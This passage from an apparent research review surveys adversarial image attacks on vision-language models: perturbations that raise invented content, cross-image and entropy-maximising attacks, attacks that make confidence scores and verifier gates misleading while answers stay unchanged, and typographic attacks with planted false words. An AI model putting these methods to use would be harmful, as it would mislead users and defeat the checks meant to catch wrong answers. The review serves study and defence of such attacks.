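The attack often had a larger effect on models already using a method to reduce invented content. One such method, OPERA, penalises sink patterns while the model writes. It cut MiniGPT-4's rate of invented content on unaltered images from 58% to 44%, but the attack raised it back to between 57% and 61%. In five other combinations of model and method, an attack at 8/255 raised the rate by 4 to 11 points. Stopping each answer before a sink appeared reduced invented content, but also shortened answers by 45% on average and cut their quality score by 64%.

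The answers stayed about as long and fluent when the images were altered, so readers would have no garbled text to warn them. The study did not measure hedging or confidence. It shows that an attacker can add some errors to fluent descriptions, but most of the falsehoods were there before the attack.

### Spreading an error across several images

Attention can also carry the effect of an altered image to unaltered ones. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about several images at once. They assumed an attacker who controls an advertisement or a comment on a web page but not the other pictures there. Using full access to the open model Mantis-CLIP, they trained two universal perturbations, which are patterns that can be added to any image. Part of the training objective increases the attention that tokens from unaltered images and text give to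 tokens from the altered images.

The same two patterns worked on other open models. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the average attack success rate at a budget of 12/255 was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier methods. Adding more than two altered images made little difference.

An attack counted as successful if the model gave a wrong answer, usually to a multiple-choice question. In one example, a model counted two running white compact cars when there was one. A model guessing at random among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so a high success rate may only mean that the model could no longer use the images. Ishmam and colleagues did not measure whether the model's confidence fell.

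### Maximising uncertainty about the next word

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, set out to make models unreliable without choosing any particular error. They suggest that website owners could use such images to keep out AI agents. Their attack chooses δ to maximise

(1/J) × [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_J)], where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

J is the number of models attacked at once, and p_j is the set of probabilities that model j gives to possible next tokens immediately after the prompt. H is the Shannon entropy, summed over the 50 most probable tokens, where p(v) is the probability of token v. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all 50 are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.33 for a model that gives 90% to "The" and 10% to "A", and 1.39 for a model that gives 25% to each of four tokens.

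The researchers altered a screenshot of a web page using gradients from four small open models: Qwen3-VL (2 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion), and LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 (7 billion each). They divided the entropy after the attack by the entropy for the clean screenshot or for random noise, whichever was higher, so a ratio above 1 means the attack raised entropy more than noise alone did. The table gives the best average ratio in each test.

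| Test | Unlimited budget | Budget of about 2.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, full access | 5.08 | 2.30 |
| Whole image, held-out model | 1.65 | 1.13 |

An unlimited budget lets every pixel take any value, so the result can look like coloured static. Changes within a budget of 2.5/255 are too small to see. For the held-out tests, the researchers computed the image against two models from one family and tried it on a model from the other. Most of the effect disappeared in these tests, even with an unlimited budget. Qwen3-VL, the newest of the four models, was still vulnerable to direct attack with full access, and its ratio reached 6.84.

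Altering only a square in the centre of the screenshot also worked. The average ratio was 3.05 in the 2025 version of the paper, which used a 224 by 224 pixel square, and 1.94 in Hoscilowicz and Janicki's 2026 version, which used a smaller square on a smaller screenshot. The web page named differs between the two versions (the CCRU homepage and the BBC homepage), but the results for the whole-image tests are identical, so it is unclear which page produced the published figures. The researchers say that other websites gave similar results.

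They sorted the models' failures into five kinds, only some of which are confident falsehoods.

| Failure | What the model does | Confident falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Says it cannot see or process the image | No |
| Subtle | Gets the general subject right but gives wrong or uninformative details | Sometimes |
| Language switch | Changes to a non-English script without being asked | Depends on the content |
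| Delusional | Describes objects that are not there | Yes |
| Collapse | Repeats itself and stops making sense | No |

A single image could cause different failures in different models. Given a screenshot with an altered square, LLaVA-1.5 described a person wearing a necklace and LLaVA-1.6 described two separate photographs. Qwen3-VL refused to help, and Qwen2.5-VL replied that it could not see an image. An average rise in entropy therefore doesn't measure how many models gave a confident false description.

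### Why a confusing image can produce a fluent answer

Hoscilowicz and Janicki then took images made with no limit on how much the pixels could change and gave them to seven commercial models with the prompt "Describe this image." At one setting of the search's step size, GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro described scenes unrelated to the image. GPT-5.1 reported a dramatic moment in a soccer match, and o3 an educational display titled "Cell factory". In other examples, GPT-4o described a vending machine in detail and GPT-5 a map of central Europe. Gemini 3.0 recognised the image as corrupted static or noise, and Gemini 2.5 was not fooled either. Grok 4 called it a jailbreak image, meaning an attempt to get around its safety rules, and refused to help.

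These fluent answers are puzzling because the objective raises uncertainty. They may occur partly because the objective measures uncertainty only about the first token of the answer. A model might give similar probabilities to "The", "This", "A" and "An" and still describe the same scene after any of them. The rest of the sentence continues from the chosen word and need not reflect how close the choice was, so later tokens could have high probabilities even if the first did not.

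Results from the open models partly support this. In the whole-image tests, collapse usually came with the highest entropy, and subtle and delusional answers with smaller rises. An image that transfers weakly might therefore raise a commercial model's entropy enough to mislead it without making it incoherent. However, nobody measured entropy in the commercial models, and entropy in the open models was a poor predictor of whether an image would fool a commercial one. The largest step size gave the highest entropy ratio on held-out models (1.65), but the images made with it fooled none of the seven commercial models.

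The models may also have simply been describing an uninformative picture. Ahmed and colleagues found that many models answer questions about all-black images as if something were there. Hoscilowicz and Janicki compared their attack with random noise on the open models but report no such comparison for the commercial ones. Their failed images count somewhat against this explanation, since those also had an unlimited budget. But the paper gives one result for each model and setting, not a success rate over many images, so chance could explain some of the differences.

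The faint images, altered by about 2.5/255, did not transfer, and every commercial model described the original web page accurately. The false descriptions therefore came from images whose alteration a person would notice immediately, unlike the Roaccutane photograph, in which the product remained recognisable.

Researchers could test the explanation on the open models by recording the probability of every token in a false description and comparing these probabilities with those for descriptions of random noise. If the later tokens had high probabilities, the model would have had low confidence in its opening words but high confidence in the false details that followed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attacks target confidence scores directly, so they don't require inferring confidence from how fluent an answer sounds.

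## Experiments that change a model's confidence while its answer stays the same

When an altered image changes a model's answer, the confidence score usually changes too, because it now applies to a different answer. That makes it hard to tell whether the image reduced the model's doubt. Khanmohammadi and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding every altered image that changed the answer by even one character. If the score changed on the remaining images, the model had become more or less confident in the same answer.

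Researchers first ran this kind of experiment on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a classifier's confidence in its right labels and raised its confidence in its wrong ones. They describe a classifier that mistakes one dog for a cat but is less confident in that label than in any of its correct ones. An attacker can do some damage by raising that confidence above the classifier's confidence in a single correct label, without changing any label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made classifiers overconfident or underconfident with few queries, and found significant limitations in the defences they tried.

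### How AUROC measures a confidence score

AUROC, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, comes from comparing every right answer with every wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs.

Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.83. If an attacker raises the wrong answers' scores to 0.95 and 0.85, the right answer scores higher in only one pair, and AUROC falls to 0.17.

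AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the attacker could also have reached 0.17 by lowering the right answers' scores to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, without making the model any surer of a wrong answer. A fall in AUROC therefore proves that the score has become misleading, but not that the attack created confident falsehoods.

### The models, the scores and the search

Khanmohammadi's team tested four open models with 2 billion to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The questions came from three benchmarks. GQA and VQAv2 contain questions about the contents of photographs, and POPE contains questions about whether a particular object is present. For each model and benchmark, the team selected 500 questions that the model answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

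They attacked seven internal confidence scores:

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Token probability | Uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer |
| P(IK) | A small trained network, or probe, reads the hidden state at the end of the question |
| SAPLMA | A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the answer |
| CCPS | Estimates how stable the answer is when the hidden states change slightly |
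| CCPS-D | A version of CCPS that gives the attacker usable gradients |
| FULL | Combines the individual scores |
| COUPLED | A probe reads only the parts of the hidden state that separate the chosen tokens from their closest rivals |

The attacker had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each image, a 15-step gradient search pushed the score down if the answer was right and up if it was wrong. The search could try images that changed the answer, but it could return only an image that preserved it. The team then reran the model on each final image. The answer was byte-for-byte identical in 11,959 of 12,000 cases, and the team excluded the other 41.

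If the search found no harmful image that kept the answer the same, the question stayed in the test with its original image and score, so the results understate the attack's effect on the images it did change. By one standard measure of visual similarity, the changes were about as large as those from cropping two pixels off a photograph and resizing it. A person looking closely could notice them in a minority of images.

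### Wrong answers outrank right ones

On the original images, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. The attack cut every median to 0.09 or lower. An AUROC of 0.09 means that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one in about 91% of pairs. The table gives the range of medians across the three benchmarks.

| Model | Original images | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker does not know |
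|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.44 |

The last column covers only P(IK) and SAPLMA, the two scores for which the team had separate data to set up the attack. The attacker guessed which answers were right from the model's original confidence, then lowered high scores and raised low ones. The AUROC of each score fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This attack is weaker partly because the guess is often wrong. Also, exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 only lowers it to 0.20, not close to zero.

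Someone who prepares a single misleading photograph usually knows what it shows, so it is realistic to assume they know which answers are right. With the model's weights, they can also check what the model will answer. The version of the attack that doesn't use this knowledge matters more for an attacker who alters thousands of images without looking at them.

AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of score, model and benchmark. The exception was the COUPLED score for Molmo2 on POPE.

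### Why one score stayed above chance

Two photographs can lead a model to the same answer when only one of the answers is right. If the model says "yes" both times, the answers themselves can't reveal which is wrong, so only the score can separate them. Khanmohammadi's team split AUROC into a part for pairs like this and a part for pairs with different answers:

A = w × A_same + (1 − w) × A_cross.

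Here A is the AUROC under attack, and w is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers have the same text. A_same is the AUROC among those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC among the rest. The equation is always true, because it only regroups the pairs that make up the average. For COUPLED on Molmo2 and POPE, it gives

0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 ≈ 0.52.

About half of the pairs shared an answer because nearly all POPE answers are "yes" or "no". Among those pairs, the score still did slightly better than guessing, which was enough to keep the total above 0.5.

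The attacker can make two answers with the same text indistinguishable if the ranges over which it can move their scores overlap. For COUPLED on POPE, the ranges overlapped in only 36% of such pairs with Molmo2 but 99.8% with InternVL3.5, where the AUROC among those pairs fell to 0.002. COUPLED's scores may be harder to move because it uses the parts of the hidden state that determine the answer, and the attacker has to keep the answer the same. This can't be the full explanation, because the attack succeeded against COUPLED in the other 11 combinations of model and benchmark.

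The surviving score would be of little use in practice. Its AUROC was only 0.67 before the attack, and the confidence interval around 0.52 includes 0.5. Ranking answers without the image, only by how often the same text had been right on other questions, would reach about 0.59.

Long answers leave no same-text pairs. When the team prompted the models to reason, median answer lengths ranged from 77 to 97 tokens, and w fell to zero. P(IK) and SAPLMA still dropped below chance on Gemma and Molmo2, to between 0.38 and 0.43. On InternVL3.5 and LLaVA they stayed between 0.58 and 0.62, modestly lower than before the attack. Neither model size nor the strength of the original signal accounts for the difference, and the team could not explain it.

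### How much else changes when the answer does not

A model can write the same answer while assigning a much lower probability to each word. If it gives "yes" a probability of 90% on the original image and 55% on the altered one, it still writes "yes". The change in its confidence score might then accurately reflect the change in these probabilities.

To test this, the team limited how far the full set of next-token probabilities could move at each position in the answer. They measured the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

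KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of token v with the original and altered images. The limit was 0.2 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With two possible tokens, a shift from 90% and 10% to 62% and 38% uses up that allowance, so the limit still permits a noticeable change.

Under this limit, the fall in SAPLMA's AUROC was on average 62% as large as the original, and its AUROC remained below chance for every model and benchmark. With a limit of 0.05 nats, the fall was 36% as large as the original, and only four of the 12 results were below chance. Part of the effect therefore comes from changes in the token probabilities.

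Gemma provides the best evidence that altered images can lower AUROC without detectably changing a model's answers. Its probabilities are so sensitive that changing pixels by one step out of 255 moves them by 0.11 nats on average. At the 0.2-nat limit, the answers sampled from Gemma with altered images differed from its normal answers no more than two normal batches differed from each other. Even so, 83% to 93% of the fall in AUROC remained.

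The team also calculated the average direction in which the attack moved the hidden state, then added it to the hidden state while the models processed unaltered photographs. This lowered the SAPLMA score by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the model, and had a similar effect with a plain grey image. A random change of the same size had a much smaller effect. The score can apparently shift without any change in the visual evidence for the answer.

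### What happens at a confidence gate

A product may withhold the answers that its confidence gate rejects, or send them to a person. Raising the threshold blocks more wrong answers but also more right ones.

Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. A gate accepts 560 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 97% of the accepted answers are right. An attacker then alters the images without changing any answers, and the gate accepts 160 right answers and 160 wrong ones. Only 50% of the accepted answers are now right, compared with 80% if there were no gate.

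Khanmohammadi's team measured the same kind of reversal. They used the FULL score to decide which answers to accept, set the threshold so that 10% of wrong answers on the original images would pass, and kept that threshold during the attack. With InternVL3.5 on POPE, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 0.744 to 0.182. The first figure is fairly low because half the answers in the test set were wrong. This attack targeted the token-probability score rather than FULL. When the attack targeted FULL directly, the share fell to 0.081.

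The next table adjusts the POPE results to each model's normal error rate. It gives the percentage of accepted answers that were right.

| Model | No gate | Gate, original images | Gate, images aimed at token probability | Gate, images aimed at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 90% | 96% | 65% | 43% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88% | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 88% | 96% | 73% | 56% |
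| Gemma-3-12B | 86% | 97% | 91% | 44% |

Across all three benchmarks, the gate was worse than having no gate in eight of 12 cases when the images were aimed at token probability, and in all 12 when they were aimed at the gate.

The team also counted the wrong answers that moved from rejected to accepted at the gate, which settles what AUROC leaves open. When the attacker targeted the gate, between 22% and 89% of wrong answers gained enough confidence to pass, depending on the model and benchmark. By this measure, an image can remove a model's uncertainty about a falsehood. The user would see the same answer as before, but the gate would no longer protect them from it.

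### Attempts to protect the score

The most direct remedy is to train probes on attacked images. The team trained new ones to minimise

error on original images + β × the largest change an attack caused in the score, averaged over questions.

A larger β makes the probe steadier but less informative. For Gemma on POPE, the smallest β gave an AUROC of 0.87 on original images and 0.06 under attack, while the largest gave 0.63 on original images and 0.39 under attack. The probe can't change the hidden states it reads, so it becomes steadier only by ignoring the parts that the attack changes. Those parts also carry information about whether the answer is right.

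Before training, the team decided that a successful probe would need an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and a higher AUROC on original images than the answer text alone would give. No probe met both conditions on any of the 12 combinations. The closest, for LLaVA on POPE, averaged 0.76 on original images and 0.54 under attack. The team did not retrain the vision-language models, though doing so might make their hidden states more reliable inputs for a probe.

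Another option is to ask a second model, the verifier, whether the first model's answer is right. The team tried 12 pairings and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier, while still requiring the first model's answer to stay the same.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Average AUROC of the verifier |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None (images computed against the first model) | 0.571 |
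| Can see whether the verifier approves an answer | 0.601 |
| Can see its numerical score | 0.480 |
| Full access to its weights and gradients | 0.287 |

An attacker with no access to the verifier did limited harm to it, while the first model's own confidence score fell to about 0.05 on the same images. A verifier is therefore an improvement when the attacker can't access it. But its average of 0.655 without an attack is lower than the medians for the internal scores, and two of the 12 verifiers did no better than guessing on POPE. The figure for full access also understates the danger, because in the nine pairings where the team could compute exact gradients for the verifier, its AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.223.

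The team also tried processing the image before the model received it. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the attacker could still move the P(IK) score over 38% to 76% of the original range. The compression also changed 3% to 36% of the model's own answers. Blurring, cropping and reducing the number of colours typically left more of the range intact. None of these tests involved an attacker who expected the processing, so they may overstate the protection.

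Randomised smoothing shows how large that overstatement can be. The method adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages the resulting scores. For LLaVA on GQA, SAPLMA with smoothing kept an AUROC of 0.78 when the attacker did not account for the smoothing. When the attacker included the random noise in the search, the AUROC fell to 0.20.

### Images that change the answer and raise confidence

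Khanmohammadi's attack requires a model whose answer is already wrong. To create a new falsehood, an attacker has to change the answer without making the model uncertain. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that an attack can do this even when it doesn't target confidence.

CLIP classifies an image by turning the image's similarities to captions such as "This is a photo of a dog" into probabilities. Lu's team attacked it on 16 datasets with three standard methods and a perturbation budget of only 1/255. On most datasets, the attacks lowered both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty, measured as entropy.

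This may be because such attacks commonly maximise −log p(correct label), which keeps rising after the model has switched to a wrong label. Suppose CLIP gives 60% to "dog", the correct label, 30% to "wolf" and 10% to "fox", for an entropy of 0.90. If the attack continues until the probabilities are 2%, 95% and 3%, the entropy falls to 0.23. The model was most uncertain when two labels were about equally likely, and the attack continued well past that point.

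Lu and colleagues' remedy fine-tunes the image encoder to keep both the ranking of labels and the strength of the evidence. Ordinary probabilities preserve only the ranking and relative size. To keep the total, the team assigned each label k an amount of evidence

α_k = exp[(s_k + 1) / 0.07],

where s_k is the similarity between the image and the label's caption. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 give two labels probabilities of 81% and 19%, and so do similarities of 0.20 and 0.10. The total evidence is about four times as great in the first case, which lets the training method treat the second image as the less certain one.

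The amounts α₁, α₂ and so on define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of label probabilities is. The team trained the encoder on attacked images with the loss

L = L_ce + λ × KL[Dir(α_attacked) ‖ Dir(α_original)].

L_ce penalises a low probability for the right label. The other term, with weight λ, penalises any difference between the model's evidence for the original image and its evidence for the attacked one.

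Under one of the three attacks, fine-tuning raised average accuracy across the datasets from 4% to 31%, but accuracy on original images fell from 64% to 54%. Training with L_ce alone gave 29% under attack and 44% on original images, so the evidence term improved accuracy more on original images than under attack. The tuned model also had lower calibration error than competing methods under a stronger attack. On satellite photographs, its accuracy under attack was only about 3%.

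Lu's attackers were trying to change the label, not the uncertainty score. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that defences against label changes don't sufficiently protect calibration, because an attacker can target confidence directly. CLIP chooses from a list of labels instead of writing answers, so its falling entropy is only indirect evidence about a full vision-language model.

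### Scores the attack did not target

Some methods estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. Khanmohammadi's team did not attack these methods. The Gemma result gives some hope that they would remain reliable, since Gemma's sampled answers stayed normal while its hidden-state score became misleading. But an attacker could target the sampled answers instead.

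Agreement between repeated answers can also be misleading without an attacker. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that models often encode ambiguous images too confidently, so their answers vary too little and measuring agreement underestimates uncertainty. Its alternative keeps the question fixed, makes small changes to the image and measures how much the answers vary. This performed better across five models, but the tests used ambiguous images rather than images designed to defeat the method.

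*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less computation because it needs only one answer. It treats features near the model's output as evidence for or against each possible result. One score rises when strong evidence points both ways, and another rises when there is little evidence. On a test set of four kinds of failure, including errors caused by adversarial images, the two scores improved on earlier methods by a relative 10.4% and 7.5% in AUROC. An attack on the answer can therefore leave detectable signs of uncertainty, unlike the attacks that made CLIP more certain. Khanmohammadi's attacker easily moved other single-pass scores, so these two would need to be tested against an attacker trying to move them.

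The attack on confidence also requires the model's weights and a separate search for each image. Images computed against Gemma or LLaVA lowered the AUROC of token probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on the same model, but by at most 0.05 on any other model. A single pattern added to every image had barely more effect than random noise. The danger is therefore clearest for products built on open models, and these results don't show that an outsider could do the same to a commercial assistant.

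These experiments also don't establish that an image can raise the confidence a model states in words. Stated confidence barely changed under the ordinary image damage that Ferdous tested, and Khanmohammadi's team left it out of their main experiments. Their only result for it comes from testing Gemma on GQA with the same fixed pattern applied to every image. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.55 before the change and 0.56 after it, so it carried little useful signal to begin with. The team did not search for images that would change it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that altered text can seriously distort stated confidence in language models without image input, and that most of the countermeasures tested were ineffective or made the problem worse.

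## Tests of misleading words placed in pictures

A typographic attack can be carried out with a pen and needs no access to the model's weights. Goh and colleagues discovered CLIP's weakness to it in 2021 using handwritten labels. They described the model as "reading first, looking later", according to Iranmanesh and Liu's *Not What You Asked For* (2026). Researchers have since tested more than a hundred models with misleading words, mostly by counting wrong answers.

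### How written words enter CLIP's summary of an image

CLIP's developers trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training raised the similarity between each picture's representation and its caption's, and lowered the similarity between the picture's representation and those of other captions in the same batch. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so an image encoder that recognizes written words will match more pairs correctly. Nothing in the objective trains it to distinguish a picture of a taxi from a picture of the word "taxi".

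*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a clock beside a note reading "taxi". A CLIP-type model gave "taxi" a probability of 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. Accuracy on photographs with misleading notes depended heavily on the training data, ranging from 68% to 92% across ten encoders of the same design trained on different collections of images and captions.

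Other researchers have traced how CLIP's image encoder processes words in a picture. The encoder splits the picture into patches and adds an extra token that collects information from them. The final state of this token represents the whole image. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head computes its own weights for how much one token takes from another.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, pasted false labels onto photographs and trained linear classifiers to recover either the object or the word from the summary token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time.

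To find the heads responsible, the team put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and computed a score for each head:

T = (attention from the summary token to patches with text) ÷ (attention from the summary token to all patches), summed over the photographs.

A head that gives 0.45 of its attention to patches with text and 0.15 to the rest of the picture contributes 0.75 (0.45 / 0.60) for that photograph. In the smallest encoder, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of its layers. The word became easy to recover from the summary token only after the layers that contained these heads. The team's final selections included at most 10.1% of the heads in any encoder.

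A head could attend to text without causing the error, so Hufe's team also changed the attention directly. In the selected heads, they set the summary token's attention to itself to α and scaled its attention to the patches to total 1 − α. Raising α weakened the attack, and lowering it made the false label more probable. This is good evidence that these heads transfer information about the word to the summary token.

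Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for such heads in a different way. They picked random directions in each head's output space and measured how much each patch contributed to the output in that direction:

contribution of patch j = A_j × (V_j − F).

A_j is the attention the head gives to patch j, V_j is how strongly that patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. If patches with text contribute most of F for many directions, the head probably carries information about words. In one large CLIP model, the team stopped the heads they had found from passing patch information to the summary token. On a standard set of labelled object photographs, the share that the model classified by the false word fell from 42% to 14%.

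These heads cause CLIP's errors but explain only a small part of those found in newer, full vision-language models, whose language part usually reads all the visual tokens instead of a single summary. When Liu's team switched off similar heads in seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, average accuracy under attack rose by at most 1.7 percentage points. The method may have missed some relevant heads, because it had to use the first visual token in place of the missing summary token.

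### From sticky notes to planned text

SCAM contains 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. Westerhoff's team also made two copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the word put back in a computer font. Any difference between the copies therefore comes from the writing, not the object or the note.

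Misleading handwritten words lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by 26 percentage points on average, and misleading words in a computer font lowered it by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. The number of parameters in the encoder made no noticeable difference, but encoders that cut the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they can read smaller writing.

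The team also tested vision-language models that answer in text, asking each to choose between the object and the written word. Accuracy was at least 97% without the writing. With it, an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 40%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the writing must have drawn the model towards the false word. GPT-4o (2024) scored 97% with the writing, and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored 91%.

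A better language model seems to compensate for a vulnerable encoder. All the LLaVA models in the test use an encoder that scored only 34% on its own, yet the 13-billion-parameter version scored 58% and the 34-billion-parameter version scored 85%. In a preliminary experiment, replacing the encoder in a LLaVA model with a more resistant one brought no clear improvement. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had earlier reported that more capable models were also less affected by added words, though still vulnerable.

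In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues had models choose false labels that would be more plausible than, for example, "taxi" on a sticky note next to a clock. In one version, the model named the category most easily confused with the right one. In another, GPT-4V also wrote a sentence to make the false label more believable. For a photograph of an old Volkswagen, it proposed "Audi" and explained the car's appearance as an old design reimagined for a modern era. The team printed the text in white margins above and below the photograph so that it would not cover anything useful.

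Random false labels lowered GPT-4V's accuracy only from 73% to 66%, but labels with explanations lowered it to 32%. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 51% to 27% with random labels and to 10% with explanations. Adding an explanation taken from a different image barely lowered GPT-4V's accuracy further, which suggests that it checked the explanation against the picture to some extent. MiniGPT4 was the least affected, possibly because it reads text poorly, and its accuracy was only 28% to begin with.

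In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) tried to make false text look as if it belonged in the scene. GPT-4o took the photograph, the question and the right answer as input, then chose one to three misleading words and a plausible surface for them. An image generator drew the words there. For a question about the contents of an ice cream freezer, it drew the word "veggies" on the wall above the freezer.

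Across four models, the error rate on two-choice questions rose from 12% with the original images to 44% with the attack. Words pasted in the centre of the picture raised it only to 29%. GPT-4o's average error rate across all the tests rose from 16% to 34%. The added words looked more natural than in earlier attacks, but ChatGPT still rated how well they fitted the scene at only 4.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Cao's team also printed some of the words, placed them in real scenes and took new photographs, which misled several models. The four cases they present show that the attack can work outside a computer, but are too few to show how often it does.

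Most of the models in these original tests are now obsolete. *QuISE*, which proposes a defence, reports newer scores for all three kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without any defence.

| Model | Handwritten notes (SCAM) | Text planned for the scene (SceneTAP) | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
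| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini makes few errors on the sticky-note test, but false labels chosen to be plausible still caused it to make many. Part of the difference comes from the questions. The self-generated attacks use photographs of particular car models, aircraft, flowers, pets and dishes, which models sometimes misidentify even without added text. On clean photographs of aircraft, for example, Qwen2.5-VL was right 65% of the time and InternVL3.5 only 41%. But the difficulty of the photographs can't explain why InternVL3.5's accuracy fell to 4.5% under attack.

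The Qwen3-VL models that Liu's team tested are also recent. With misleading words in the picture and no intervention, the 8-billion-parameter version correctly answered 74% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones. The words did not cause all of its errors. The newest models in all these attack benchmarks date from 2025, so the scores may overstate how vulnerable the leading models of late 2026 are.

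### Meaning matters more than appearance

Misleading text could disrupt a model just by adding a conspicuous object to the picture. *QuISE* tests this by changing either the look of the text or its meaning. The experiment used 600 attacked images, 200 from each of the three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B answered the same questions about every version of each image.

Five changes affected only the text's appearance: blur, lower contrast, a different font, a slight rotation and a smaller size. Another five altered or removed its meaning: replacing the word with a vague one such as "object", replacing it with meaningless characters, corrupting some of its letters, erasing it, and covering it with a blank patch.

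| Version of the image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacked | 57.1% |
| Appearance of the text changed | 64.6% |
| Meaning changed or removed | 86.6% |
| Clean | 88.9% |

Changing the word's meaning recovered about 93% of the accuracy lost to the attack, compared with about 24% for changing its appearance. The comparison is a little uneven because the changes in appearance were mild (the rotation, for instance, was only six degrees), while erasing or covering the word removed both its appearance and its meaning. Replacing the word with vague words or meaningless strings is the fairer test, since this left something that looked like text in the same place.

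In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that the models read words in images almost perfectly and recognised the colour of the text, but were poor at recognising font styles. A person might distrust a label because the lettering looks wrong for the product, but a model that barely registers font style would be less likely to notice the mismatch.

False words do the most harm when they could answer the user's question. *QuISE* tested this with 1,810 images, replacing the misleading text with words that varied in whether they were relevant to the question and whether they fitted the picture. For a question about the colour of a cloth, a colour word was relevant, while the name of another visible object was not. Relevant words that contradicted the picture left accuracy 10 to 12 percentage points lower than relevant words that fitted it. With irrelevant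 words, accuracy was close to its level on clean images, and whether the words fitted the picture made little difference.

Cao's team had seen a similar pattern in an older model, LLaVA-1.5. They put four kinds of words in the centre of 100 pictures, and words related to both the question and the scene misled the model most often. A note reading "taxi" would therefore be unlikely to mislead a model about the time on a clock, though a note with a false time might. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask has to guess which false words will mislead the model.

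### When people and models read different words

A model can also report the wrong text when a picture contains two phrases. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecoyBench, a set of 300 images in which two phrases of the same length occupy the same space. Thin, sharp outlines form one phrase and soft shading forms the other. In the example that gives the paper its title, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

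To check whether both phrases were legible, ten people read the images, two per image. They read the outlined phrase correctly 99.7% of the time and the shaded phrase 96.3%. They had no time limit and could view the images from any distance, so these figures measure what people can read with some effort, not what they notice at a glance.

İncidelen's team then tested six commercial models from 2025 and 2026. When asked only to transcribe all the text, the models read the outlined phrase correctly in 80% to 99% of images and never read the shaded one. The table shows the results when the team also told the models that there were two phrases and how to look for each.

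| Model | Outlined phrase right | Shaded phrase right | Average number of texts returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 0.0% | 1.99 |
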